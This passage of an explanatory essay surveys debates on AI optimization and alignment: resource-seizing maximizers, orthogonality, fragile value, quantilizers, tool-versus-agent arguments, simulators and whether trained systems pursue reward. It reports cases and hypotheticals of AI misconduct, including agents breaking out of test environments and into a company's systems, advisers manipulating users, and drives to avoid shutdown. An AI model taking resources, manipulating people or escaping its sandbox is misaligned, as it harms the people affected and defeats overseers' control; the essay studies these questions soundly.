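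Suppose the AI's region has ten cells, all 0, and people live in another region of ten cells. If the AI leaves the people alone, it must burn five of its own cells to change the other five, so it ends up with five 1s. If it burns the people's cells instead, it can change all ten of its own to 1. A maximizer therefore burns all ten of the people's cells, and the chance that people get what they need is zero, even lower than 1 in 1,024.

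An AI that cares about the people's region doesn't necessarily protect it either. If the AI also wants 1s there, it will turn nearly all of the people's cells into 1s or burn them. Either result is good only if people happened to want it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer several more optimistic views:

- Some people expect a powerful AI to ignore us because space has far more resources than Earth. They replied that the AI could take both. It would leave Earth alone only if using it cost more than it yielded, and each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.
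- Others expect it to cooperate, since trade is also useful for almost any goal. In the model, it trades only as long as trade brings in more than force does, so the argument for cooperation fails if the AI becomes much stronger than all of humanity.

The result depends on the AI having a use for the energy. If all ten of its cells were already 1, it would gain nothing by burning anyone else's. The agent in the model also always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and it is not part of the world it acts on. The proof therefore shows what a perfect maximizer would do, but not how capable a real system must be before it does the same. The missing premise is well supported for agents that can always use more resources and are strong enough to take them. For weaker agents, or agents with goals that are easy to satisfy completely, it remains a guess.

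### Can any goal go with any ability?

Yudkowsky's claim that any utility function can be plugged in applies to a machine with a separate place for one, like the machine he imagined in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends the idea to intelligent agents in general. It holds that, in principle, almost any degree of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

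Bostrom included the word "almost" to allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stressed that the thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't mean engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine any goal they like.

Greater intelligence need not bring better values, though many people expect it to. A machine that is very good at making paperclips, for example, has no reason to decide that it has made enough. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may become more moral than we are, and cited the fact that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, replied that this correlation may depend on human brains and societies, which a machine doesn't share.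 They thought the word "intelligence" encourages the mistake because people associate it with being honest, careful and modest, so they wrote "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence".

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This was his answer to the objection that there are moral truths, which a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly and lack whatever ability it takes to understand them.

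This answer works for which minds are possible, but we also want to know which minds people will build. In the toy case, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten features out of twenty and 1,024 ways to set them, so about 189 million targets name exactly ten features, and only one of those is the target people need. But engineers don't pick targets at random, and they will usually try to get close to what somebody wants. Bostrom listed the designers' intentions first among the ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would do, provided the designers are able to build in the goals they have in mind. The number of bad targets is therefore a reason to worry only if the designers are likely to miss and a near miss is dangerous.

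### Is a near miss dangerous?

In January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. People care about many things, and he thought that for more than one of them, though not necessarily all, losing it alone would leave the future almost worthless. His best-known example is boredom. Minds that shared all our other values but never got bored might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

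The toy case assumes that value is fragile, because it counts a future as good only if all ten features are right. If each feature instead contributed a tenth of the total value, a future with nine of them right would be 90% as good as the best one, and setting all ten at random would give half the total value on average. So the 1 in 1,024 figure depends on how people value the combination of features, as well as on how many features the AI leaves to chance.

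Muehlhauser and Helm supported the claim that value is fragile with an imaginary "Golem Genie" that will enforce any moral theory precisely and throughout the universe. Told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one pleasant experience. Told to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because this is easier than giving them what they want now.

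These examples are strong evidence against handing over power to any theory with a single simple principle, but weaker evidence about more complicated targets. Muehlhauser and Helm didn't think the problem was hopeless, and recommended looking at theories that define value by what people would want under better conditions than today's.

Some critics think boredom is a bad example. A mind that seeks new information will do better at almost any task, so a powerful AI should have something like boredom whatever its goals. But an AI that explores only because exploring helps it reach its goals will stop when it expects to learn nothing else useful. People also enjoy novelty for its own sake, and that enjoyment could still disappear.

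A more serious difficulty is that people's values differ. If a small difference were always enough to ruin the future, a future built to one person's exact taste would be worthless to most other people. Either people's values are closer than they seem, at least on the points that matter most, or value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thought. In 2008 Lara Foster, a commenter on *Optimization*, asked why any of the blog's few readers should expect to like the sum of everyone's preferences.

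It is also unclear whether anyone can state the target beforehand. Roko pointed out that a car maker can describe the car he wants, but people who set off a transformation by machines much smarter than themselves may lack the concepts to describe the result they want. Yudkowsky replied that new knowledge often only gives people new ways to reach an old goal. Candle makers who had never heard of geothermal energy wanted light, and so do people who dig miles underground for heat to power their lamps. He allowed that someone might have to restate the goal itself in new terms, which is where a near miss could happen.

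### Optimizing less

If the danger comes from pushing too hard, setting a modest target isn't enough to prevent it. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If it maximizes expected utility and has nothing better to do, it will check again, and may acquire more resources to keep checking.

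The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough. An AI satisfied with a 99% chance of having made 32 paperclips could stop after counting them once. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubted that this would be safe, since building a powerful maximizer and letting it do the work is also good enough.

In 2015, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design that makes extreme plans unlikely. She called it a quantilizer, and it works as follows:

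1. Choose a baseline, which gives the probability of each action if, for example, an ordinary person were doing the job.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the baseline probability.
4. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

The quantilizer multiplies every probability in the part it keeps by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If a person would do something catastrophic once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 would do so at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows beforehand which actions are catastrophic.

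The limit can be expressed in Yudkowsky's bits if we measure over actions instead of outcomes. Choosing from the best 1,024th of the baseline takes at least 10 bits and multiplies any risk by at most 1,024. Each extra bit doubles that maximum. The commenter who thought the Outcome Pump would usually send a fire crew was making a similar point, because a Pump that only has to get the mother out of the building selects from futures that might have happened anyway.

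A quantilizer is only as safe as its baseline. It also works poorly on tasks that the baseline would almost never achieve. If a person would find a cure by chance once in 10¹⁵ attempts, q has to be about 10⁻¹⁵ to make success likely, and the limit on the risk is then too loose to be useful. Small risks also add up. An AI with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per decision has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in 10,000 independent decisions.

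Limited optimization therefore answers the claim that a powerful system must have the right target, but it does so by giving up some of the power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accepted it as one of two ways to avoid the danger. The other was to find a goal that gives the AI the right incentives toward people. The only course they thought untenable was to build powerful agents that maximize goals omitting part of what people value, and to let those agents act on a large scale.

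### Is the conclusion in the definition?

One objection is that Yudkowsky's definition settles the argument in advance. If intelligence means steering toward one's own preferences, an intelligent system can obviously have terrible ones. Someone who thinks intelligence includes wisdom, or the ability to see that a goal is pointless, would call a paperclip maximizer clever at best.

This is a fair complaint about the word. But renaming the machine doesn't make it less dangerous, and Yudkowsky was willing to do without the word "intelligence" altogether. The definition lets us ask whether a powerful machine without wisdom is possible before we agree on what intelligence really is, though it doesn't establish that such a machine is possible.

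Roko objected to another of the definition's assumptions. He wrote that Yudkowsky had come close to equating "mind" with "utility maximizing agent", which made maximizers seem like the only kind of AI anyone could build. He compared this to buying a shiny new hammer and seeing nails everywhere. He also thought that a design's mathematical simplicity was no reason to build it.

This is a stronger point, because every step of the argument assumes a system that has one ordering and uses its abilities to move up it. If an AI had great abilities but no stable target, or used its abilities only when someone asked, we couldn't use the argument to predict what it would do. Omohundro's reasoning suggests that such an AI might turn itself into a maximizer, but only if it already cares enough about some goal to want to pursue it better. For a system without such a goal, the danger would depend on what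 its users asked for and how it carried out their requests.

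## A machine that only gives advice

In October 2008, a reader commenting on the post that named Yudkowsky's definition described a machine that only gives advice. After spending some time with a user, it works out the user's goals and learns enough about the world to recommend a nearly ideal course of action. The reader would call this machine intelligent, even though it doesn't steer toward any target of its own, and suggested that intelligence might simply be problem-solving.

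The same reader thought that intelligence was something inside a mind and that behaviour was only evidence of it. The reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody were there to move its pieces, or if it gave its moves in a form people couldn't read. Someone asked in reply how anyone could tell a Deep Blue with no way to affect the world from a heavy, inert metal box. Another commenter joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate.

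The joke works because nobody could ever find evidence of the tree's talent. But an engineer could open Deep Blue, read its program and see it comparing positions, and it would start winning again if someone reconnected its screen. The reply about the metal box therefore shows how outsiders usually detect intelligence, not that a disconnected machine has none. Yudkowsky's definition can count a disconnected machine as intelligent if it concerns what a system could do when connected.

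The reply doesn't help with the advice machine, which has an output. Suppose Kasparov and Mr. G both consult it during their game, and it tells each of them his best move. No ranking of the possible results explains this behaviour, because the machine helps each player against the other. "It recommends the best move to whoever asks" explains it very well, so the machine has a preference ordering over answers rather than results. If a player has 32 legal moves and the machine names the best one, the answer scores 5 bits.

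Yudkowsky could count answers as outcomes, which would make the machine intelligent by his definition. But then we could infer little from its intelligence about what happens to the world, and he defined intelligence as steering to make that inference possible. He could also treat the user and the machine as a single optimization process with the user's target. This fits his preference for the word "process", but it makes the pair intelligent rather than the machine. Chollet's definition avoids the problem because the tester sets the task. The reader found a gap in Yudkowsky's definition, at least as a general account of intelligence.

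### Google Maps

The later dispute was mainly about which machines people would build. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. He thought that if the institute built a vastly superhuman AI to maximize a "Friendly" utility function, there would be more than a 90% chance of disaster, even if 100 experts had checked the argument that it was safe. He also complained that the institute simply assumed that advanced AI would maximize a utility function.

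Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which he called far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. It considers several routes, scores them by distance, likely traffic and so on, and displays the best. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky admitted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as to any behaviour, but the program isn't trying to maximize anything and so has no reason to trick the driver.

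He called such a program a tool, and distinguished it from an agent by the second of two steps:

1. Calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data.
2. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, including the likely effects of the action and what the alternatives are. An agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky thought programmers could usually choose either version of the second step. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show Jeopardy!, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with their scores. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence involves scoring possible actions before taking any. If so, programmers could always leave out the instruction to act.

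He expected people to object that a tool has to act to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Others had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power quickly. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do this wouldn't bother with a theory of Friendliness, so security measures would be more useful than the theory.

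Karnofsky used the word "intelligent" for a program without goals, but he wasn't trying to refute Yudkowsky's definition. The first step is the kind of search Yudkowsky had in mind, with a model that predicts the result of each action and a score for each result. Karnofsky disputed the forecast that the most capable systems would also carry out the actions they found.

### Choosing what to tell the user

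Yudkowsky replied later in 2012. His strongest point was that explaining a plan is itself an action, and that the machine must choose among many possible explanations. In the comments, a reader called Viliam_Bur imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that he will certainly die soon. The prediction comes true because the patient despairs on hearing it and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

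Changing how the machine scores its explanations leads to other failures. If it scores them by how good the result is, it may tell the user a falsehood that leads him to do the right thing. If it scores them by how happy the user is, it may persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim any particular failure was certain. He thought "Just make suggestions" sounds safe only because people imagine a helpful person following the instruction, but a programmer has to specify what counts as a good suggestion.

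Designers could give the machine a fixed way of displaying its plans, so that it doesn't choose explanations by their effects. Google Maps, for example, draws a route the same way however the driver is likely to react. But a fixed display works only if the user can understand the plan. Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine recommended a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, people might not even be able to check that the protein would fold as predicted. They would have to trust the machine or ask it to find an explanation they would accept, and then it would again be choosing explanations by their effects.

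Yudkowsky also doubted that the first step was as simple as it looked. Even a route planner can't check every route, and on harder problems a search finds a good plan but never the best one. The plan it finds depends on which plans the method can find easily, as well as on what the user wants. So a tool could score every plan correctly and still recommend one with side effects that nobody had thought to mention.

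Karnofsky answered in the comments that software developers had often made complicated programs understandable. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films viewers would like, blended 107 algorithms, so it would be hard to say why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed, from intuition alone, that the people who built it had good ways to see why it recommended a film, and he said he might look into it.

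Yudkowsky addressed which systems people would build by noting that most software acts without asking, although the software people notice is the kind that makes suggestions. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, a computer reassigns its memory and a trading program places orders.

He accepted that a machine that only gives advice might be the best design, but thought building one safely would require much the same expertise as building a Friendly AI. His reply weakens Karnofsky's claim that tools are much safer, but the advice machine is still a problem for the definition, because an adviser can mislead its user while having no preference about anything beyond the answer.

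### Taking the human out

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he later updated, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools even if tools were safer. People want advice to get something done, and they would rather have the machine do it for them.

A human who approves every decision also limits how fast the whole system can work. Suppose a program takes one second to decide and a person takes another second to approve the decision. Removing the person doubles the speed. If a better program needs only a hundredth of a second, removing the person makes the system 101 times faster. So the speedup from removing the person grows as the program gets faster.

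Gwern's example of the human becoming a burden was "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the computer suggested. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, even clicking on the wrong square.

He also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. He added that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing. The argument compares only performance on the task, but Karnofsky preferred tools because agents can do harm outside the task.

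Gwern supported the claim with examples where making choices helps a system learn. Researchers who can stop a trial once the result is clear may need only a fraction of the usual number of participants. A neural network does better if it can focus on the important parts of an image. But a network that chooses where to look needn't have any goal beyond recognising the image. These examples are good evidence that capable tools make many choices, but much weaker evidence that they will steer the world toward a target.

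His point about navigation apps bears more directly on the definition, because thousands of drivers act on the advice and so change the traffic that the app is predicting. Braess's paradox, which Gwern mentions, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns by two routes, each combining a wide road that always takes 45 minutes with a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars. If the drivers split evenly, each journey takes 65 minutes. An app then reveals a shortcut that takes almost no time and lets a driver use both narrow roads and neither wide one. The first driver to take it arrives in about 40 minutes. Once everyone takes it, the journey takes 80 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching back alone.

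The navigation app has made every journey 15 minutes longer while giving each driver the fastest route. It has changed the future considerably without steering toward that result, so we can learn little about its optimization power from its effect on the world. Gwern did not dispute Yudkowsky's definition, and his economic argument strengthens the forecast that people will build agents.

### Services without an overall goal

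In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler questioned both the forecast and the usual idea of intelligence. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, time and budget. One service would develop new ones. Together they could do anything a general intelligence could, including improving AI itself, without any single system having to pursue an overall goal. People could still build general-purpose agents, but only as one product among many.

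Drexler's example was cancer research. Other researchers had worried that a superintelligent machine ordered to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replied that nobody would organise the work as a single task. Separate systems would model cells, run experiments, compare proposals and look for risks, while doctors, patients and regulators kept the decisions the law already reserves for people.

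He also thought that people use "intelligence" for two different things, calling a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being good at something. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert, and AI companies routinely release systems that have stopped learning. This criticism addressed earlier definitions of superintelligence, but Yudkowsky's definition is also hard to apply to Drexler's proposal. A collection of services can be competent in many domains even if each service is as narrow as the bee or the beaver, and the collection needn't have a preference ordering.

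Suppose a hospital asks a planning service for ways to treat 100 patients. Plan A costs $10 million and cures 80, plan B costs $5 million and cures 60, and plan C costs $12 million and cures 70. The service can discard C, because A is cheaper and cures more people. It can show the hospital both A and B and let the hospital decide whether 20 more cures are worth $5 million. Drexler recommended this approach because systems that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

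Drexler also answered Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation. Suppose one treatment has a value of 90 and a 20% chance that the patient accepts it, and another has a value of 60 and an 80% chance. If refusing treatment is worth nothing, the expected values are 18 and 48. A machine that maximizes the expected result will recommend the second treatment, or look for words that will get the patient to accept the first. A machine that scores each treatment as if the patient had accepted it will recommend the first, and gains nothing by pressing him. This removes one incentive to manipulate, though somebody still has to decide how the machine explains its recommendation. Drexler also warned that competition might favour machines whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

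He agreed with Gwern that speed would push people to hand over control in trading and missile defence. But he thought strategy was different, since a plan that takes years to carry out can wait for a person to choose it. A critic replied that an individual might still pay a great deal for an agent that could make money by any means, with almost no supervision. Its many quick decisions would add up to a strategy that nobody had chosen.

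### From answering to acting

Four years later, Drexler thought his general model fitted reality quite well, although he had not expected anything like language models. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, which also looked back at the dispute, treated Karnofsky's claim that advanced AI would be a tool by default as a fairly concrete prediction.

Karnofsky was largely right about early language models, which return text for a person to read. But one commenter recalls that it took only a few weeks in June 2020 for somebody to connect OpenAI's model to a computer's command line and try to make it work by itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had written and run its own programs in one of ARC Prize's test games. Two months earlier, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

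*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them, as Gwern had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This single case shows initiative in pursuing an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that the model had a goal of its own.

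Karnofsky's two steps are still separate in these systems. In the ARC Prize games, Astra wrote each move as text and the harness carried it out. Without the harness, Astra could only have told a human player what to do next.

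## A language model that predicts text

Astra's moves in the ARC Prize games were pieces of text, which a language model produces indirectly. The model's main part is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network takes the beginning of a text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Ordinary program code then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

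*What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026), a classroom exercise from USC, demonstrates text prediction with a small model called TinyLlama. Students type "The most important thing about education is" and see the ten most likely next words with their probabilities.

It isn't obvious whether the optimizer here is the procedure that trains the network, the network itself, or the character whose words the network produces, such as a helpful assistant.

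### From predicting to assisting

Training starts with random weights and a huge collection of text. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus explains that the sentence "The answer is a question" gives the network four words to predict. It has to predict "answer" from "The", "is" from "The answer", and so on. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes the actual next words more probable.

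The program scores a prediction by the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why the raw probability would be a bad score. Suppose the next word is "blue" 80% of the time and "grey" otherwise. A network that gave the true probabilities would average 0.68. (The page has 0.64, which leaves out the times when the word is "grey".) A network that always put 100% on "blue" would average 0.8, so training would reward false certainty. With base-2 logarithms, the first network would average −0.72 and the second minus infinity, because it gave "grey" a probability of zero.

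Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Yudkowsky's example is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a network that is given the product first has to factor it to predict the primes.

A network with only this training continues whatever text it receives. After a question, it may produce an answer, more questions, or the rest of a story in which a character asked the question. Companies make it hold a conversation by formatting the text as a transcript between a user and an assistant, and stopping the network when the assistant's part ends. *LLMs screenwriters vs characters* (2025) compares the network to a screenwriter and the assistant to a character. If the user says his name is John, the network predicts that the assistant greets him by name. It predicts the assistant's own name the same way, by giving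 a probability to each possible next word after "My name is".

Companies then train the network further, usually on sample conversations and then by reinforcement learning, in which the network writes whole answers, the training program gives each one a score called a reward, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of a coding agent that earns a reward for each test its code passes, plus a score from another model. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a LessWrong post, objects to calling language models next-token predictors mainly because of this later training, arguing that prediction alone produces fairly weak models that mimic text.

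### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote that people discussing optimizers, partly following Yudkowsky, were mixing up two kinds of process. A selection process tries many candidates, evaluates each one, and keeps the best. A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which adjusts its course as it flies but can't go back and try a different one.

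Yudkowsky's formula suits selection, because the candidates and the scoring rule are explicit and we can compare the result with a random candidate. To apply it to control, someone first has to decide what else could have happened and which utility function to use. Demski thought one could measure a controller's power against many utility functions, none of which is the "correct" one.

Training a language model is selection. The program tries one setting of the weights after another and scores each by an explicit rule, and only the final setting matters. But the program finishes before anyone uses the network, so if an assistant later persuades someone to sell a house, the training program isn't steering the sale, even though it made the assistant persuasive.

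Writing an answer is closer to control. Each token limits what can sensibly follow, and the network can't take one back. To write a rhyming couplet, it has to prepare for the last word of a line before reaching it. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic researchers found structures inside a network that detect the idea "rhymes with rabbit", and changed what the network wrote by altering them. This is good evidence that a network can steer within a text, although a rhyme is a very modest target.

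Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which examined what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Demski pointed out that a plant does no such search, yet it achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings. He thought a network without internal search might similarly push hard toward a harmful result, though not by deliberately planning a betrayal.

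Many powerful systems combine the two processes. A chess program gets one attempt at each game, but it compares many moves before choosing one. Language models that write out long reasoning before answering are similar, because they can sketch an approach, reject it and try another.

We also can't tell from the training objective how a network works inside. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents parts of the problem as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates them. Nobody could have guessed this from the words "next-token prediction", so we can't use those words to rule out planning or goals either.

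Demski came to suspect that he had separated two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, though he said he was still somewhat confused. If he was right, asking whether a network "is" an optimizer means asking two questions at once, whether it compares alternatives internally and how reliably the one answer it gives brings about some result.

### The simulator and its characters

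janus thought that the goals belong to the characters. The laws of physics govern both a woman on her way home and a rock rolling down a hill, but the laws don't want to get home. In the same way, janus argued, a network trained to predict text can produce a character who wants something, a rival who wants the opposite, or a weather report. janus called the network a simulator, and the things it produces simulacra.

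The essay's central claim is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. janus derived this from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the assumption that agents are predictable. A better predictor therefore doesn't necessarily produce more capable characters. For example, a model has to predict a beginner's blunders to predict the beginner's chess moves well.

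janus admitted that anyone can describe the network as maximizing some utility function, as Shah had shown for every policy, but gave several reasons why this is a poor description. The writers of the training text wanted incompatible things and seldom pursued them perfectly. Some tokens, like the year in a date, don't serve anybody's goal. And when the next word is uncertain, the logarithmic score rewards the network for spreading its probabilities, whereas a maximizer has no need to act more randomly just because it is uncertain.

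According to janus, Gwern said that anyone who uses such a model for long enough comes to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replied that an agent that cared about predicting text would have reasons to write text that is easy to predict, to improve itself and to prevent anyone from switching it off. These are much like Omohundro's drives. But in basic training, the network only predicts text that already exists, so the training gives it no incentive to influence what it will have to predict.

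This argument is strong for networks that have had only basic training, but much weaker for assistants, because reinforcement learning scores what the network itself writes. The same character also appears in nearly every conversation with an assistant, so it matters less in practice whether we attribute a lasting goal to the character or to the network.

A language model can be dangerous even if only its characters have goals. *No, really, it predicts next tokens* describes these characters as masks on a model that only predicts tokens. But if a mask would write instructions for building dangerous machines, the model will produce those instructions, and following them is just as dangerous whichever part had the goal.

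### A letter worth 1,261 bits

A tenant asks a language model for a letter of complaint about a broken boiler and gets one that is 100 tokens long. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token takes about 15.61 bits to specify, so there are about 2^1,561 possible texts of this length. The number that would serve the tenant equally well is unknown, but suppose it is 2^300 and that no text would serve her better. By Yudkowsky's formula, the letter then scores 1,561 − 300 = 1,261 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million result.

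This very high score is not evidence that the network wanted to help the tenant, or wanted anything at all. The formula takes a preference ordering as an input, and here we used the tenant's. A lawyer who wrote the same letter would also score 1,261 bits, as would a photocopier that reproduced it.

The landlord can ask the same network for a letter refusing the repair. If as many texts would suit him as suited the tenant, his letter also scores 1,261 bits by his ordering. It scores almost nothing by the tenant's ordering, since she would rather receive 100 random tokens than a good argument against her. We therefore can't infer from a large score which ordering belongs to the network.

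A string of 100 random tokens also scores 1,561 bits if we choose an ordering that puts that string first. Yudkowsky's compression test excludes this case, as it did the 30 coin flips. The tenant's letter passes the test because it has a shorter description. If it takes 100 bits to say what she wanted and 300 more to identify her letter among the suitable ones, the description is 400 bits long instead of 1,561.

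The letter also passes his simpler-rule test. The network's weights give an exact description that doesn't mention wants, but it is billions of numbers long, so for most people "It tries to write what the user asks for" is the better description.

The score also depends on the baseline, and drawing tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary is an unrealistic baseline for a language model. Suppose a network with only basic training would write a suitable letter once in 16 attempts, and later training made it succeed every time. The second network scores 4 bits relative to the first. The other 1,257 bits of its score against the even-draw baseline come from learning to predict what people write.

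Those 4 bits could still matter more than the rest. Training the network to argue for the landlord whenever a tenant asked for help might take equally few bits, and the network would then use all the skill it had gained from prediction to do so.

### Predicting and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world". Steering is the idea from 2008. Yudkowsky's earlier account already involved prediction, since a machine that steers needs a model of what its actions will lead to, but the book gives the two equal weight. It also applies both terms to narrow systems: the stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers toward checkmate. Breadth, which Yudkowsky had included in the 2008 phrase, becomes a separate question.

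The new version makes it easier to see why the target is a special problem. Good predictors of the same thing tend to agree, because there is one right answer. If engineers train several systems to predict what a camera pointed at the sky will show next, the good ones will all predict blue, grey or black. Two equally skilled generals, however, can steer toward opposite results. More data and computing power may correct a system's mistaken predictions, but they won't by themselves make it steer toward the results people want.

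Yudkowsky and Soares support the split with a coherence argument based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, an agent that wastes nothing acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Its probabilities can be more or less accurate, but the theorem doesn't favour any particular utility function.

If prediction and steering are separate, a machine that only predicts seems possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligent one could stay that way. To predict the physical world, it may need to design an experiment, discover halfway through that its magnets are too weak, and change its plan. Choosing what to think about next is also a kind of steering.

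This is plausible for a system that collects its own data, but less so for a network that trains on a fixed set of texts and can't run experiments. Steering one's own thoughts toward an accurate prediction is also different from steering the world. Demski had noticed the same difference in search programs, which act as controllers when they choose what to try next, but only to find a good candidate quickly.

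Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument about reinforcement learning. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, they say that once a model is trained to succeed at tasks, its outputs are no longer pure predictions and "also have a quality of steering". For example, ChatGPT might be able to predict that a dirty joke will end in a swear word, but it will often use another punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

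The same reasoning applies to longer tasks. A network that gives up at the first obstacle fails, so training makes it less likely to give up and more likely to notice the obstacle and find a way around it. On their website's *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when they say an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it reliably steers toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it has feelings.

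In this sense of "want", almost any system that can finish a long and difficult task wants to finish it, at least while working on it. The danger depends on whether the system also steers the future when nobody has given it a task, or goes beyond the task it has.

Soares had made the argument in an earlier post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He added, with "even less argument", that the system need not want what its trainers rewarded. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it gave them a taste for good meals and warm nights, and people later invented birth control. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* describes a hypothetical AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences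 could produce a red barn during training, but they would lead to different behaviour if the AI became much more capable.

### What a reward does

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained system does not optimize reward. He was writing about training methods in which reward only changes the weights, so that whatever the system did before a high reward becomes more likely in similar situations. This can happen without the system representing the reward or having it as a goal.

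Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner thought it would have no reason to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up. To test whether a system optimizes reward, he asks whether it would choose the reward without the finished task or the finished task without the reward.

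Turner's argument undermines the claim that reinforcement learning must produce a machine that maximizes its reward. It also undermines the hope of making AI safe by finding a reward that would be harmless to maximize, since the system may care about something else. But a system trained this way can still steer, as the robot in his example steers toward a tidy room. Turner and Soares agree that a system may not want what its trainers reward. They disagree more about what it will want instead. Turner expected it to have many particular concerns that grow out of its tasks.

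*When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from Gwern, who thought reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. Some methods train a system to predict future reward and plan to maximize it. Turner accepted that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, explicitly maximizes reward. The dispute is therefore partly about which methods produce the systems people use.

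In 2025, Turner acknowledged a gap in his argument. He had imagined a system that starts training with no idea of reward, so training could only strengthen its thoughts about the task. But a language model has already trained on a lot of text about rewards and AIs that seek them. If it thinks about reward while it works, reinforcement learning could strengthen those thoughts too. Turner now considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, but he still didn't expect it to arise by itself.

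How Redwood Research's coding agent behaves in training may not reveal what its habits are directed at. Code that passes the tests earns a high reward whether those habits are directed at good code, at passing tests or at the reward itself. To find out which, researchers would have to put the agent in a situation where these lead to different choices.

### An objection to the word

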